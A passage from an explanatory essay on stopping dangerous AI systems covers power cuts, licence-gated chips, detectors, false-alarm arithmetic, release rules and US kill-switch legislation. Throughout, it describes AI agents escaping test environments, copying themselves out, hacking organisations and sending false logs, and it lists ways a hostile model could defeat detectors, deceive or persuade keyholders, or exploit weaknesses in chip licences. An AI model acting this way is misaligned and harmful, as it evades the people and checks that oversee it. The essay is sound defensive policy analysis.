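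| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly if the private firms didn't act voluntarily. They consider a court order the realistic route and a cut at the grid "at best a weak backstop". The five failure modes they identify include difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

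Their main scenario is deliberately modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates more credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot control the adapted version. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a wider catastrophe, but here they would probably hesitate.

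In this scenario the best cut seems to be on rung 4, where the building's operator can open the breakers that feed the firm's racks and leave the other tenants running. Disconnecting the whole building from the grid would be slower and would threaten everyone in it, and the agent would probably keep running on the generators. A good power hold inside the building would make rung 4 faster and more reliable, though an unwilling operator could still refuse to use it.

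The ladder's six layers of protection aren't independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several of the failures itself, by deceiving the people who watch it, persuading those who would order the shutdown, or breaking into the computers that would carry it out. Multiplying six small failure probabilities together would therefore give far too much confidence. A hand-operated breaker resists a computer break-in, but it doesn't protect against false logs, because the person next to it would have no reason to pull it.

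### When the load hangs in more than one place

All of this assumes the operator knows which building to cut off. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centres. The job is manageable for someone who has access to the switchgear and permission to use it. This is compatible with the pessimism of the Brown paper, which is mostly about who could act lawfully and how fast.

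Barnett and colleagues are far less hopeful about stopping a system that has spread to personal computers or a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. They say it is unclear whether anyone could shut such a system down, and that finding it might be effectively impossible. The measures they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons, which could themselves do about as much damage as the disaster they are meant to stop.

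*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing now in making society harder for an AI to attack, which implies that no hold would work.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off individual servers may not stop them. If one company owns all the computers, it can stop the system by opening enough breakers. An agent may also run small programs on outside machines while its model stays in the company's data centre. Cutting off that data centre stops the model, but a simple program left running elsewhere could still do damage. The winch comparison fails only when the full model runs elsewhere or the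 agent can continue its work on another company's model.

Colgan and colleagues stress that running a model for users takes far less computing power than training it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, but a single server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has enough memory to run it. That server draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric kettles. Some current models probably need several such servers, which would still fit in a cupboard.

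A copy of that size would use too little power to be noticed on the electricity system. Wharton describes draft NERC rules that would require the owners of computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to register. About 5,000 such servers would use that much power, ignoring cooling. The register would help officials find the sites that can train a leading model, but it would miss most of the sites that can run one. Barnett and colleagues suggest concentrating AI chips in a small number of declared data centres, which they rate as needing significant effort. Another approach is to use chips that stop unless someone renews their permission, so that the control would apply wherever the chips are.

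A local cut works against copying only if

detection time + decision time + cutting time < copying time

Breakers affect only the third term, which may be the smallest. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says that the OpenAI models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. After a delay that long, it hardly matters whether a breaker cuts the power in a tenth of a second or the batteries keep the machines running for another ten minutes.

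Lengthening the copying time may be more useful. If the only line out of the building carried 10 megabits per second, the 810 gigabytes would take seven and a half days to leave. The line could still carry roughly 300,000 short words of text a second, enough for many conversations but not for a large commercial service or one that handles video. Compressing the parameters to a quarter of their size would cut the time to under two days, less than the four days in July. The limit also has to come from the line itself or from equipment that the model can't reach, because software can change a speed setting in a router.

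## AI chips that stop unless permission is renewed

A breaker stops only the computers it feeds, and someone has to know which building they are in. A chip that needed regular permission to keep working would stop when that permission ran out, even in a building nobody had found. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a circuit design for such a chip. The design is a dead-man's switch because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, but withholding a signal still stops it.

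### One cycle of a security block

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block does a simple job the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. It also keeps a counter, called its usage allowance, and does its job only while the counter is above zero.

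The blocks use public-key cryptography, in which a secret private key produces signatures and a matching public key can check them but can't produce them. An authoriser, perhaps a regulator, holds the private key. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip's wiring. One cycle goes like this:

1. The chip powers on, and every block sets its allowance to zero.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number.
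3. Software collects the numbers and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser agrees, it signs each number. The signed message is a licence.
5. Software carries the licences back, and each block checks that the signature is genuine and matches its own number.
6. If so, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
7. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs. At zero it stops working until another licence arrives.

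The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice, because a block accepts only a signature on its current number. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The block resembles a spring-applied brake at the start and end of the cycle, but not in between:

| Spring-applied brake | Security block |
|---|---|
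| Without current, the springs clamp the disc | At power-on the allowance is zero, so the block does no work |
| Any sufficient current opens it | Only a licence for the block's current number opens it |
| The coil needs current the whole time | The block stores permission and uses it up |
| It closes a fraction of a second after the current stops | It stops when the stored permission runs out, which may take days |

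Both holds engage without a command, so the block passes the first test. But the stored permission is like a battery that keeps a brake coil energised after someone has cut the supply. Crane designers try to eliminate such stray sources of current, whereas Petrie deliberately stores permission so that a chip can keep working between licences.

A power cut erases the permission stored in each block. Opening a data centre's breakers for a few seconds would therefore cancel days of permission, and the chips would stay stopped after the power came back. A compromised program that could reclose the breakers would still lack the licences to restart the chips. The drawback is that an accidental blackout would also stop every chip until the authoriser issued new licences.

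### Ten thousand blocks on one chip

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

The large number of blocks defends against people with physical access to the chip. An attacker might use a laser or a voltage spike to make a block skip its check, or rewire the block with a focused ion beam. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. To use a chip, the project would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means more than 50 million precise edits.

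Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. A small signature circuit can leak information through its power use, and resisting this and other attacks takes extra circuitry. Experience with smartcards suggests that 40,000 is a tight limit. But even if each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 percent of the chip, and 2,500 blocks would fit in the original 0.5 percent. The objection therefore concerns design effort more than feasibility.

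### Carrying a licence and forging one

The second test requires a step in the release path that no program can perform. For these chips, software handles most of the path. It collects the random numbers, sends them across a network and brings back the licences. A compromised program could do all of this, but it couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key. It could also delay or destroy licences, but that would only stop the chip.

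The hold therefore works only while that signing key stays secret. Someone who copies the key can release every chip that accepts it, anywhere in the world, whereas a thief with the key to a padlocked breaker still has to travel to the breaker. The released chips would work normally, so nothing would look wrong.

Petrie proposes storing the key in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without revealing the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate on each signature, so that one theft isn't enough. (Who those parties should be is a separate problem.)

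None of these parties could have people review every request. A cluster of 16,000 chips, the number Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, would have 160 million blocks. If each block needed one licence a day, the authoriser would have to produce about 1,850 signatures a second, so a program has to apply the rules that people set. An attacker who compromised that program could use it to get the security module to sign any licence, releasing the hold through software alone without stealing the key. Each party to a joint signature therefore needs its own separately built program, because a flaw in a shared one could defeat all their checks.

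Another difficulty is that the random numbers don't identify the chip they came from. A company with a legitimate cluster could mix in requests from smuggled chips, and the authoriser would see only a longer list of numbers. It could compare the length of the list with the number of chips the company has declared. A variant in Petrie's paper would help more, by replacing the random number with the block's own identity number and a count of the licences used so far. The block records the count in antifuses, tiny links that a high-voltage pulse closes permanently, and 2,000 of them are enough for daily licences over five years. Petrie suggests this variant because random-number generators are hard to verify, but it would also let the authoriser see which block each request came from.

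Owners might also stockpile licences. Petrie's rules for the counter set no maximum, so an owner could collect a month's worth in an afternoon unless the authoriser kept track. A cap in the circuit would be a simple remedy.

A licence lets a chip calculate but doesn't restrict what it calculates. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or workloads as future work.

### How long a chip runs after a refusal

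Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, use a satellite link or carry the messages on a storage device. The length of the licence also determines how long a chip can keep working after the authoriser refuses to renew it. With three-day licences, a network failure of almost three days would do no harm, but a hostile model could keep running for just as long, which is easily enough time to send out a copy of itself over a fast link.

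Shorter licences would close the gap, but they would need renewing more often. The one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested to *Scientific American* would require about 2.7 million signatures a second for the cluster above, unless one signature could cover many blocks. Any network fault longer than a minute would also stop the whole cluster.

The delay can also be longer than it looks, because the allowance counts operations instead of hours. A chip with three days' allowance at full speed can run for a month at a tenth of that speed, provided it never loses power. An owner who expects renewal to be refused could save the allowance for the most important work. A limit in hours would need a clock that the owner couldn't slow down.

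Refusing a chip's licence stops everything running on it. If a model has copied itself onto servers belonging to a hundred innocent companies with valid licences, the authoriser has to identify those companies or refuse everyone. Chips made before the design existed would have no blocks.

A breaker is much better than a licence in an emergency. Licences are more useful afterwards, for keeping large numbers of chips off for months without a guard beside each one.

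### A sealed guard or a slower chip

Two other designs put the check in fewer places. One is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and several colleagues proposed. As Ansari describes it, a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors all the chip's instructions and data transfers. The processor and the chip are inside a sealed enclosure. If someone breaks the seal, the processor wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

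A guarantee processor could enforce more detailed rules than a counter can. For example, it could track how much computation went into training a model or produce evidence about the training data. But it has to run a program, which gives an inspector more to check. Ansari says it would be easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but would also be a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through it would slow the chip. The processor's designers expect some version to be feasible but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security.

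The quickest option is to put the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie had proposed this earlier, using security hardware that chips already contain. Petrie presents the scattered blocks as a stronger successor because a skilled physical attack might defeat the firmware version at a single point. A related RAND scheme, summarised by Ansari, cuts a chip to 1 percent of its computing performance when its licence expires, rather than stopping it. Ansari notes the similarity to an Intel product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

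| Design | Where the check happens | When permission runs out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The chip stops | No sealed boundary around the blocks |
| FlexHEG | One processor in a sealed enclosure | The chip stops | A single point of failure |
| Firmware licensing | The chip's existing security hardware | The chip stops, or slows to 1 percent in RAND's scheme | Physical attack at a single point |

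A chip slowed to 1 percent of its normal speed is like a load slipping slowly through a worn brake. The slowdown would make training a large model impractical, since 16,000 slowed chips have the computing power of 160 normal ones. It would be less effective at stopping someone from running a model that is already trained. The computing power of 160 chips equals that of 20 eight-chip servers, each of which can hold the largest Llama 3.1 model, although the work would be spread awkwardly over many slowed machines. However, a slowed chip lets its owner save data and find out what went wrong, which a chip that has stopped completely doesn't.

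Attackers might also replace the firmware, as the Triton attackers replaced a safety controller's software. Modern AI chips check a signature on their firmware before running it, which makes replacement much harder. But according to Ansari, RAND found that the H100's existing features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

### How far off these chips are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale. Hardware off-switches are in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but had no working prototype in the literature up to April 2026. Licence checks that build on the security features of existing commercial chips rate one step higher, as near-term. Licence checks that could resist a government with physical access to the chips are also in the third category.

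The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had begun in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. The second period depends mostly on how quickly owners replace old chips. Requiring them to retire old chips early could shorten it, but would be very expensive.

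Supporters of chip controls point to working prototypes on the H100, as *The Chip Security Act* from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund does in a reply to critics of the bill. These prototypes verify a chip's location to within about 50 miles by measuring how long a signal takes to reach it, but they don't stop a chip that is in the wrong place. They show that a chip can answer a remote challenge, which is one part of a licence system, but provide little evidence about whether thousands of blocks would work inside a chip.

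### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which would have to build many of these chips, opposes the idea. In its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that built-in kill switches "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. It lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain its processors. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

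The statement also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The driver might find Petrie's version worse, because the brake would come on whenever the dealer failed to call.

Some of the objection doesn't apply to Petrie's design. A secret back door is dangerous partly because outsiders can't examine it, but Petrie has published an outline of his circuit and recommends designs simple enough to audit. The signing key can't decrypt anything, so a thief couldn't use it to read a customer's data, as a thief with Clipper's keys could have. To release a chip, an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks, ideally of several independent designs, so no single failure would release it.

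The same redundancy makes the chip less reliable for its owner, because one faulty block can spoil the chip's calculations. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie expects standard chip testing to control this risk. Chip makers can often work around a faulty circuit, but a way to bypass a faulty security block would also let someone bypass the hold.

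The authoriser is a more serious single point of failure. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Requiring several parties to sign protects against a stolen key but makes an unwanted stop easier. If three of five must sign, for example, every chip will stop when any three refuse or can't be reached. These chips have no equivalent of a hoist brake's manual release, because anyone who held one could bypass the authoriser.

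So Nvidia's argument is fairly weak as a claim that attackers could easily unlock the chips, but much stronger as a warning about wrongful stops, especially for chips in machines that are dangerous when they stop. Limiting the blocks to chips for AI data centres would keep them out of medical scanners and cars, though hospitals also use programs that run in data centres.

### The Chip Security Act

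US lawmakers have so far favoured tracking chips over stopping them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify that advanced AI chips haven't been smuggled to places such as China. They could do this with on-site inspections, statements from a trusted company or signals that reveal a chip's location.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

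Under the kill-switch clause, this law doesn't order the government to require kill switches. The clause doesn't forbid Nvidia to build one or a customer to ask for one, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes too far in calling it a prohibition. The same list also leaves the government's other export-control powers unchanged. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, but that order would go to the company and not to the chip.

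The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the tracking bill on March 26, 2026 (CBO, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

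By November, congressional negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach three chip-export measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that some of the language comes from the Chip Security Act. It is unclear whether the clause on kill switches survived.

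The tracking requirements may also take effect slowly. In the committee's March version, the first mechanisms are due a year after the law takes effect, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not be required for about four years.

Tracking could still help prepare for licences, because an authoriser that knows where a chip is supposed to be, and can check whether it is there, has a better basis for refusing a request.

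### One signature scheme in silicon

The hold fails if someone discovers how to forge signatures without the private key. In Petrie's blocks, the signature scheme is part of the circuit, so a broken scheme can be fixed only by replacing the chip, whereas an ordinary program could be updated. Ansari notes the same problem in existing security hardware.

HAWK shows how suddenly this can happen. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer couldn't forge, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model ran for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to a September article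 from PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. An attacker who could perform a trillion steps a second would then need about seven months, instead of far longer than the age of the universe.

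Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its withdrawal did little harm. If the attack had come five years later, with HAWK built into millions of chips, anyone who could forge its signatures could have released them all. Having 10,000 blocks on each chip would not have helped, because they would all have accepted the same forgery, which is a common-cause failure. The case is especially awkward for a hold on AI because an AI model did most of the work of finding the attack. A system that the chips are supposed to stop might find the next flaw itself, and would have no reason to publish it.

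If updates could change how a block checks signatures, a flawed scheme could be replaced, but whoever controlled the updates could also release the chip. A fixed circuit meets the second test because software can't change it, but that also means it can't be repaired.

Petrie recommends mixing several signature schemes on each chip. If four schemes each protected a quarter of the blocks, breaking one would release 2,500 blocks, and the other 7,500 would still stop the chip. His main design uses ECDSA, an older scheme that has had years of use but that a large quantum computer could break. Newer schemes, such as HAWK, are meant to resist quantum computers but have had less scrutiny. Combining old and new schemes protects against both risks and adds a modest number of transistors.

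Some of the blocks could work without cryptography. Each of these blocks would contain 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser would have a copy. The block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence consists of the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who intercepts it, so after about 100 licences, enough for five years at roughly one a month, an attacker may know half the secret. A new request would then contain about 25 unknown bits, leaving 2²⁵, or 33.6 million, combinations to try. If the block accepts only one guess a second, trying them all takes 388 days, so Petrie estimates that the block could resist this attack for about a year.

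That estimate is too optimistic if the block picks new positions after every wrong guess, because some requests would then happen to contain mostly known bits. With half the secret exposed, an attacker has on average a three-quarters chance of getting each bit right, and a 0.75⁵⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1.8 million, of getting all 50 right. At one guess a second, the average wait for a single block falls to about 20 days. Doubling both the stored secret and the length of each licence would raise the wait to around 99,000 years.

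The extra bits are easy to add, but they have to stay secret on a chip that the attacker may own. An attacker who can read the antifuses under a microscope has the answer to every future request from that block. With public-key signatures, nothing stored in the block would help an attacker forge a licence.

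## What sets the hold and who may release it

A winch brake sets when its current stops, so nobody has to notice an emergency. An AI system can misbehave while its power draw and every other physical quantity stay normal, so something else has to set the hold. This could be a misbehaviour detector, a person who decides to stop the system, or the expiry of a permission, such as a chip licence.

Any of these can miss an emergency or stop a system that is working properly. False stops are more serious than they look because they give people a reason to disable the hold.

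### Detector, decision or expiry

A detector is a program or device that monitors what an AI system does, such as the commands it issues or the addresses it contacts, and trips the hold when it finds a suspicious pattern. It can act in less than a second, but only against patterns that someone thought to include. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that worked to hack other companies, sometimes undetected for months, but it is a political text and gives no details.

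A hostile model can defeat a detector by hiding what it is doing, or by triggering so many false alarms that the operators make the detector less sensitive.

People are slower than detectors, but they can consider circumstances that no rule covers. Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Kahana, in the same article, says that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A rule written beforehand, such as one that lets the night shift open the breakers without calling a manager, saves time and leaves less to argue about. It can't help if the staff don't know that anything is wrong, and a model that can falsify its own logs can keep them from finding out.

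An expiring permission stops the system unless someone renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The danger is that people renew it out of habit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and paid less attention to each request the more they saw. The approval rate alone proves little, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. The falling attention is more worrying for any scheme that requires someone to renew a permission every day.

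| Trigger | How fast it acts | Common cause of a false stop | How a hostile model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Under a second, once it recognises the problem | Unusual but harmless activity | Hide, or cause false alarms until people turn the detector down |
| Human decision | Minutes to days | A misread report or a hoax | Falsify the evidence, or persuade the person |
| Expiring permission | Up to the full length of the permission | A broken connection or an absent authoriser | Behave well until each renewal |

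An operator can combine these ways of setting the hold. A detector could cut the network at once, and a person could then decide whether to cut the power. An expiring permission would stop the system if the detector missed the problem and the person was unavailable.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a detector watches an AI system that has a real emergency on one day in 100,000. On such a day it raises the alarm 99 percent of the time. On an ordinary day it has a 0.1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the operator can expect 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones. The probability that any given alarm is real is

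0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. The detector isn't a bad one. Its alarm makes an emergency almost a thousand times more likely than it was before, but emergencies were so rare to begin with that 99 alarms in 100 are still false.

An operator with one such system would see a false alarm every 2.7 years, which is tolerable. A company that ran a thousand of them would see a false alarm every day and a real emergency every hundred days. Its staff would therefore investigate about a hundred false alarms before each real emergency.

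Better detection hardly helps. Even if a detector caught every emergency, only 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that figure to 9 percent. If a second detector made its mistakes independently of the first, stopping only when both agree would raise it to 91 percent, though the pair would miss 2 percent of emergencies instead of 1. But if one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also trips the second, the figure drops back to 9 percent.

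These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. If emergencies came once in 1,000 days, half the alarms would be real. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. So one emergency in 100,000 days looks too optimistic for a company that tests the most capable models.

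The 99 percent figure is probably optimistic as well, because developers measure detection on cases they built themselves, and a model that is trying to hide is harder to detect. If the detector caught only a tenth of real emergencies, one alarm in a thousand would be real, and the absence of an alarm would provide almost no reassurance.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A stop can be sensible even if the alarm is probably false. It is worthwhile when

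p · A > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, A is the harm that stopping would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the stop. With p at 0.0098, A has to be about 102 times C. If a stop costs a company $1 million in lost business, it should stop whenever doing so would avoid at least $102 million of harm in a real emergency.

A covers only the harm that the stop would prevent. If a model has already sent a copy of itself elsewhere, stopping the original may prevent very little of a large disaster.

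Operators will usually want to investigate an alarm, and must decide whether the system should run in the meantime. If a real emergency does harm at a steady rate of h dollars an hour, an outage costs c dollars an hour, and the alarm has probability p of being real, the system should stop during the check when p · h > c. The length of the check doesn't matter, because both costs grow in proportion to it. At $10 million of harm an hour and a 1 percent chance that the alarm is real, the expected harm of letting the system run is $100,000 an hour, so stopping is justified if an outage costs $50,000 an hour but not if it costs $200,000.

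The harm may not build at a steady rate, though. If the worst of it happens in the first minute, when a copy of the system could get out, the case for stopping before checking is much stronger. The cost of the stop also matters. Cutting the network for an hour while the computers keep running might cost a tenth as much as cutting the power, so an operator could justify it on much weaker evidence.

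The formula works less well when stopping a system endangers people. If a model helps to direct ambulances, C includes lives, and a detector that is right 1 percent of the time should not be able to stop the model unless something else can take over immediately.

### The Mottarone cable car

On 23 May 2021, a cable car cabin carrying 15 people was about to reach the top station on Mottarone, a mountain above Lake Maggiore in northern Italy. The haul cable, which pulls the cabin along a separate, fixed support cable, broke. The cabin ran backwards down the slope, came off the support cable at a pylon and fell. Fourteen people died, and a five-year-old boy survived.

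The cabin had an emergency brake that springs would close on the support cable if the haul cable broke. In normal running, hydraulic pressure held the brake open, much as on a winch. But staff had fitted fork-shaped steel clamps that kept it from closing. Such clamps are for work on the cable car when it carries no passengers. The head of operations told Italian prosecutors that he had left them in place because the brake kept engaging for no good reason and interrupting the service. Court-appointed experts later found that fatigue and corrosion had weakened the haul cable near its attachment to the cabin, and that proper checks would have revealed the damage.

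It is fairly easy to see why the staff clamped the brake. Each false stop left passengers hanging in the air, whereas haul cables almost never break, so within weeks the brake must have seemed to cause only trouble. By the formula above, clamping it was still a terrible decision, because a false stop caused some delay while the clamps put every passenger's life at risk. The staff had probably treated p as zero, but it was much higher because the cable was already failing.

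The brake would have passed the first two tests for a hold, and an inspector could have checked it, but it could not work once two steel clamps stopped its springs from applying it. The equivalent in an AI system might be a script that renews every licence automatically, or a list of important customers whose traffic the detector ignores. Someone under pressure to keep a service running could add either in an afternoon.

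A designer can make a clamp harder to forget. A cable car's controls could prevent it from carrying passengers while a clamp is fitted, and an exemption in a detector could lapse after a day unless two people renew it. But these measures only allow time for a repair. The brake's false stops came from a repairable fault, and the service should have stayed closed until the fault was fixed. Operators of AI systems should likewise treat frequent false stops as a safety fault and pay for the repair, because otherwise staff will find ways to bypass the stops.

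### Easy to set, hard to release

OSHA's rules for cranes on construction sites require the operator to obey a stop signal from anyone, while ordinary signals come from one person at a time. This is presumably because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, while an unnecessary start can crush somebody. *Guillotine* applies the same principle to AI by requiring more votes to relax the model's isolation than to tighten it.

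Making release harder also gives investigators time to work after an AI system misbehaves. An operator who has stopped a hoist can usually find the fault by looking, but finding the cause of an AI system's misbehavior may take days, and many people will want the system back during that time. If several people must agree to the release, one impatient manager cannot restart the system alone before the investigation is finished.

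How many people should have to agree? Suppose each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of falling for a false reason to release the hold, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing or being unreachable when the release is justified. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule for release | Chance that a bad release goes through | Chance that a good release fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5% | 5% |
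| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three people to approve a release prevents more bad releases and blocks fewer justified restarts than relying on one person. Requiring all three prevents even more bad releases, but it blocks one justified restart in seven.

Requiring someone to be physically present to release the hold protects against remote intruders, who can deceive three people by email but can't turn a key in a locked room. The person in the room can still believe a false report, so this requirement works best together with a second opinion.

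Separate organisations are less likely to share a mistake than three colleagues, but they need to be independent in practice. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. An auditor who had to approve a restart would feel stronger pressure, because every day of refusal would cost the client money. The state's expert panel suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them, and the same arrangement would suit the people who approve a restart.

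The main argument against a difficult release is that it makes people reluctant to set the hold. If a restart takes a week and three signatures, every false stop lasts at least a week. C in the formula might then be a hundred times as large, and the harm needed to justify pressing the button would rise by the same factor. A night-shift engineer who is unsure about an alarm and worried about their career would probably wait. A strict release rule could therefore leave a dangerous system running longer than a lax one would, and it also makes people more tempted to use a clamp.

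A reasonable compromise is to make more severe stops harder to release. One supervisor could reverse an hour-long network cut, while restarting after a full power cut would require two of three keyholders, one of them on site, and a written account of what went wrong. This works only for systems that can stand idle.

### Persuasion, coercion and sabotage

Keyholders deciding whether to approve a release will look at logs, summaries and test results. If the stopped model produced any of these, it could use them to influence the decision. The keyholders should get their evidence from equipment that the model couldn't write to, and shouldn't talk to the model while they decide. A less obvious risk is that many engineers now ask an AI assistant to read long logs, and the assistant may be another copy of the stopped model.

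Threats against keyholders need a different defence, such as a delay that nobody can shorten. American banks began fitting time locks to their vaults in the 1870s, partly because robbers had been forcing cashiers to open them. A cashier who can't open the vault before morning is much less useful to a robber. Similarly, if nobody can release a hold for the first 24 hours, an attacker can't get an immediate release by threatening a keyholder, and colleagues have a day to notice that something is wrong. The drawback is that every false stop also lasts at least a day.

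If a stop is easy to set, a competitor, an extortionist or an angry employee might use it maliciously. Where the system needs a permission that expires, an attacker only has to block the renewals. If each of a thousand employees could stop all of a company's models, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing that power in a year, the chance of at least one malicious stop would be almost 10 percent a year. The crane rule, under which anyone may stop the machine, therefore suits one rack or one robot, but a stop that affects millions of users should require at least two people.

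Governments can misuse a stop too. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The statement calls this awkward and presents a dedicated law as the better tool. The stated reason was safety, but a government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or put pressure on an ally. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports concern that British firms rely too much on foreign technology. A firm in Leeds that depends on an American model would stop when the US government ordered the model shut down, even if the British government objected.

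### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited this incident and the shutdown of the Anthropic models as the two reasons for their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

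The proposal would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to maintain a "technical capability" to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

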